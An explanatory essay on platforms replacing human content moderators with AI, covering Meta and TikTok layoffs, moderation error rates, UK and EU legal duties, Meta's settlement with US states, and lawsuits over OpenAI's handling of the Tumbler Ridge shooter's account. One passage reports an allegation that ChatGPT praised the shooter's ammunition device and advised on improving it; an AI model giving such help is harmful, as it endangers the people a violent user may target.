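Many platforms use models to choose what to show people as well as what to remove. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The court regarded the recommendation as TikTok's own expression. Other courts have disagreed, so a platform may be immune for failing to remove a video but liable for recommending it, depending on where the claimant sues.

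### How Meta and TikTok replaced their reviewers

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation firms (Meta, 2026). It argued that AI was better suited to repeatedly reviewing graphic material and dealing with scammers who keep changing their tactics. People would still decide the riskiest matters, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

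*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarises a Financial Times story reporting that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June and that the company aimed for 90% by the end of the year. Despite the headline, the 90% refers to tasks, not staff. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the target applies to specific content formats. People's share of that work would still fall from 50% to 10%, a cut of four-fifths.

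Meta also automated much of the work of its risk reviewers, who judge whether a new feature might harm users before the company releases it. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Meta said people would still handle new and complex problems. In October 2025, it cut jobs in the risk review team. Even a small team of these reviewers matters, because a feature that lets strangers find children can do more damage than any one post.

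TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would cut several hundred trust and safety jobs in Britain, about a week before London staff were due to vote on union recognition. The company said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using better technology. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes the change as a move to "AI-first moderation" and reports that dismissed workers are fighting back. A parliamentary committee asked TikTok for evidence that users would remain safe.

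TikTok made more cuts in July 2026 in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). It will have about 300 fewer jobs in Dublin, even after creating 320 new ones, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

AI did not cause all of these job losses. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that the platforms are also moving some of the work elsewhere. In Barcelona, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people who moderated for Meta, citing the end of its contract. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), a union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights. Outside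 moderation, Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped, Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*.

### How often moderation goes wrong

Moderation was unreliable before these cuts. In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month had been mistakes. At three million removals a day, that would be 300,000 to 600,000 mistakes a day. Meta then focused its automated systems on the most serious violations, and reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half by the spring. Over the same period, bullying and violent material became slightly more common on Facebook. A platform can nearly always reduce wrongful removals by missing more violations, and vice versa, so judging its accuracy requires figures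 for both.

When the pandemic sent YouTube's reviewers home in 2020, the company let software remove more videos without human review. Removals roughly doubled, to more than 11 million in three months. Users appealed about twice as often, and YouTube restored about half of the appealed videos, up from a quarter. It later brought reviewers back for more of the removal decisions. The software was far cruder than a current language model, so this is better evidence about replacing human reviewers too early than about how well AI can moderate now.

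Meta's recent results are much better. In its March tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The gain across all content seems smaller. In November, Meta said its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta employees had told the Guardian that the systems misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users now found it harder to get wrong decisions reversed.

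Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people in the languages that account for 90% of decisions but 50% more in the rest. The overall mistake rate would still fall by 13%. Speakers of the less common languages would be worse off, and the published figure would not show it. Outside researchers cannot easily check, because they do not see the deleted posts.

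Some mistakes do serious harm. In 2025 the BBC reported on people whom Instagram had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned. Several got their accounts back only after journalists contacted the company. Users in the EU can also take disputes to independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which reported in 2025 that users had won more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. This suggests that platforms' internal appeals miss many mistakes an outsider would correct. Platforms' overall error rate must be far lower than three-quarters, though, because many of those users won by default when the platform didn't send the content, and people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case.

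### Duties that name the platform

British and EU law both place duties for content moderation on the provider of the service. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires providers to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it and remove it swiftly once they are aware of it. Providers have further duties if children are likely to use their services. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires providers to explain their decisions, disclose whether they used automated means and hear complaints. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. Fines under the EU act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

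A platform that dismisses every moderator keeps all of these duties. It could not escape them by showing that a model made the decision or that another company built the model, because neither Act makes the duties depend on who did the work. This avoids the problem with vicarious liability, which requires a careless employee. It also leaves less room for the dispute among the hospital, the application developer and the model developer, since the regulator can begin with the company that the statute names.

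Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to have appropriately qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and forbids making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". A platform may therefore let a model remove a post without human involvement, but not reject the author's complaint that way. Small companies are mostly exempt from this rule.

How much work a person must do is less clear. A platform could argue that one manager who checks a sample of the model's decisions is supervising all of them. The Act's preamble describes complaints as subject to human review where a platform uses automated means, which suggests that somebody should look at each one. If that person gets ten seconds per complaint, automation bias will make the review nearly worthless, so a regulator should ask how often reviewers overturn the model and how much time they have.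 A reviewer can also do little with a complaint that contains no argument, and in October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their complaints properly or attach evidence.

These statutes protect users as a group better than they protect any one user. A nurse who mishandles one call may have been negligent, but a platform that misses one threat has not necessarily broken the Online Safety Act, because the Act's main duties concern systems and proportionate measures. The British Act also does not expressly let injured users claim damages for a breach of those duties. The EU's Act does allow users to seek compensation, though they must prove that the breach caused their loss.

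### What the American states obtained from Meta

American claimants have had to get around Section 230, and the most successful have sued over a platform's design instead of its users' posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $6 million, and both companies have appealed, according to Scientific American (2026).

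In August, days into a trial in California, Meta settled a similar case with the attorneys general of most states and territories. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of it only if its rivals accept comparable terms. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can still sue. The judge has approved the agreement, and most of its terms will last ten years, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

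Most of the settlement's terms concern when and how long teenagers use the apps, but a few affect moderation. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must give teenagers a better way to report harmful posts and answer at least 90% of their reports within six hours. It must also maintain its existing content protections for teenagers. These duties fall on the company, so replacing a moderator with a model does not end them.

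However, a model could meet a deadline by answering every report in seconds and still get many of them wrong. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents and can report problems to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the company does not otherwise have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents may never learn whether their children got good answers.

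The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, which could turn a voluntary promise into something close to a duty. Meta has told the public that people play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. If it left those appeals to a model and kept making that claim, the states might be able to act on the false statement without proving that anyone owed the banned user a human reviewer. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 largely on this theory, alleging that it made unfounded claims about the safety of its products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A company can avoid such legal claims by promising less, so they protect users only as far as its public statements go.

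### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

Moderation can also give a company knowledge that nobody else has. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company had banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. She opened another account after the ban.

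OpenAI does not dispute those facts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. The dispute is about what happened inside the company. The claimants say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI says it concluded that the threat fell below its threshold for notifying the police.

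Families, survivors, the province and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), OpenAI argued in September that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The claimants replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots and that the company had no duty to warn anybody.

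### The therapist's duty to warn

American law does not normally require people to protect strangers from somebody else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned her. After he killed her, her parents sued. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. This may mean warning the victim or calling the police. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

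Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is a good answer to the claim that the therapists' rule applies directly, but a weaker one to the broader principle, since California courts have found special relationships outside medicine, such as between universities and their students. However, an OpenAI reviewer may see only some alarming messages from a stranger, while a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger.

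The claimants must also deal with *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A young offender had said that if released he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, without saying which. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a five-year-old boy. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. If the shooter never told ChatGPT whom she meant to attack, OpenAI will rely on this case. The claimants can answer that OpenAI should have called the police, who could have investigated her without knowing her target. On 3 December the judge ordered that most of the conversations be released on 8 December, so the public may soon know how specific the threats were.

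Section 230 is a smaller obstacle here than in a claim over a missed post. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued the owner of a networking site for models. She alleged that the company knew two men were using the site to find women to rape and that it failed to warn members. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed because a warning would not have required the company to remove or edit anything on the site, but the court did not decide whether the company owed her that warning.

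ChatGPT's own answers may provide a second basis for a duty. The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and advised her on improving it. If that is true, the claimants can argue that OpenAI's product increased the danger, and a defendant who increases a danger may owe a duty without any special relationship. That argument depends on whether courts treat a chatbot as a product, or its answers as the company's conduct, and not on what the reviewers knew.

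Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' information to promptly tell the authorities if it learns of a suspected crime threatening somebody's life or safety. It is uncertain whether a chatbot's private conversations count as hosting. US federal law generally allows communications companies to disclose messages in an emergency but does not require it.

Automation complicates any duty that depends on what a company knew. The Tumbler Ridge claimants can point to two people who allegedly read the conversations and were worried. If OpenAI had left the decision to a model, there might be only a score in a log that nobody opened, and the company could say that it never knew about the threat. A court applying *Tarasoff* could instead ask what a careful company would have recognised. Without a rule like this, a company could reduce its duties by dismissing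 the reviewers who might learn of a threat.

Treating every automatic flag as knowledge would also lead companies to report many innocent people. Suppose a company has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence, and its model flags 90 of them along with one in every 1,000 other users, or about 100,000 false alarms. If the company reported every flag, the police would get more than 1,000 reports about innocent people for each one about a dangerous person, and people who only wanted to talk about violent thoughts might stop doing so. If reviewers could dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep the 90 real ones, the police would get about 1,090 reports, and roughly one in twelve would be genuine. A better model might eventually sort flags as well as people can. Until then, a company that still employs reviewers can carry out a duty to warn much more easily than one that doesn't.
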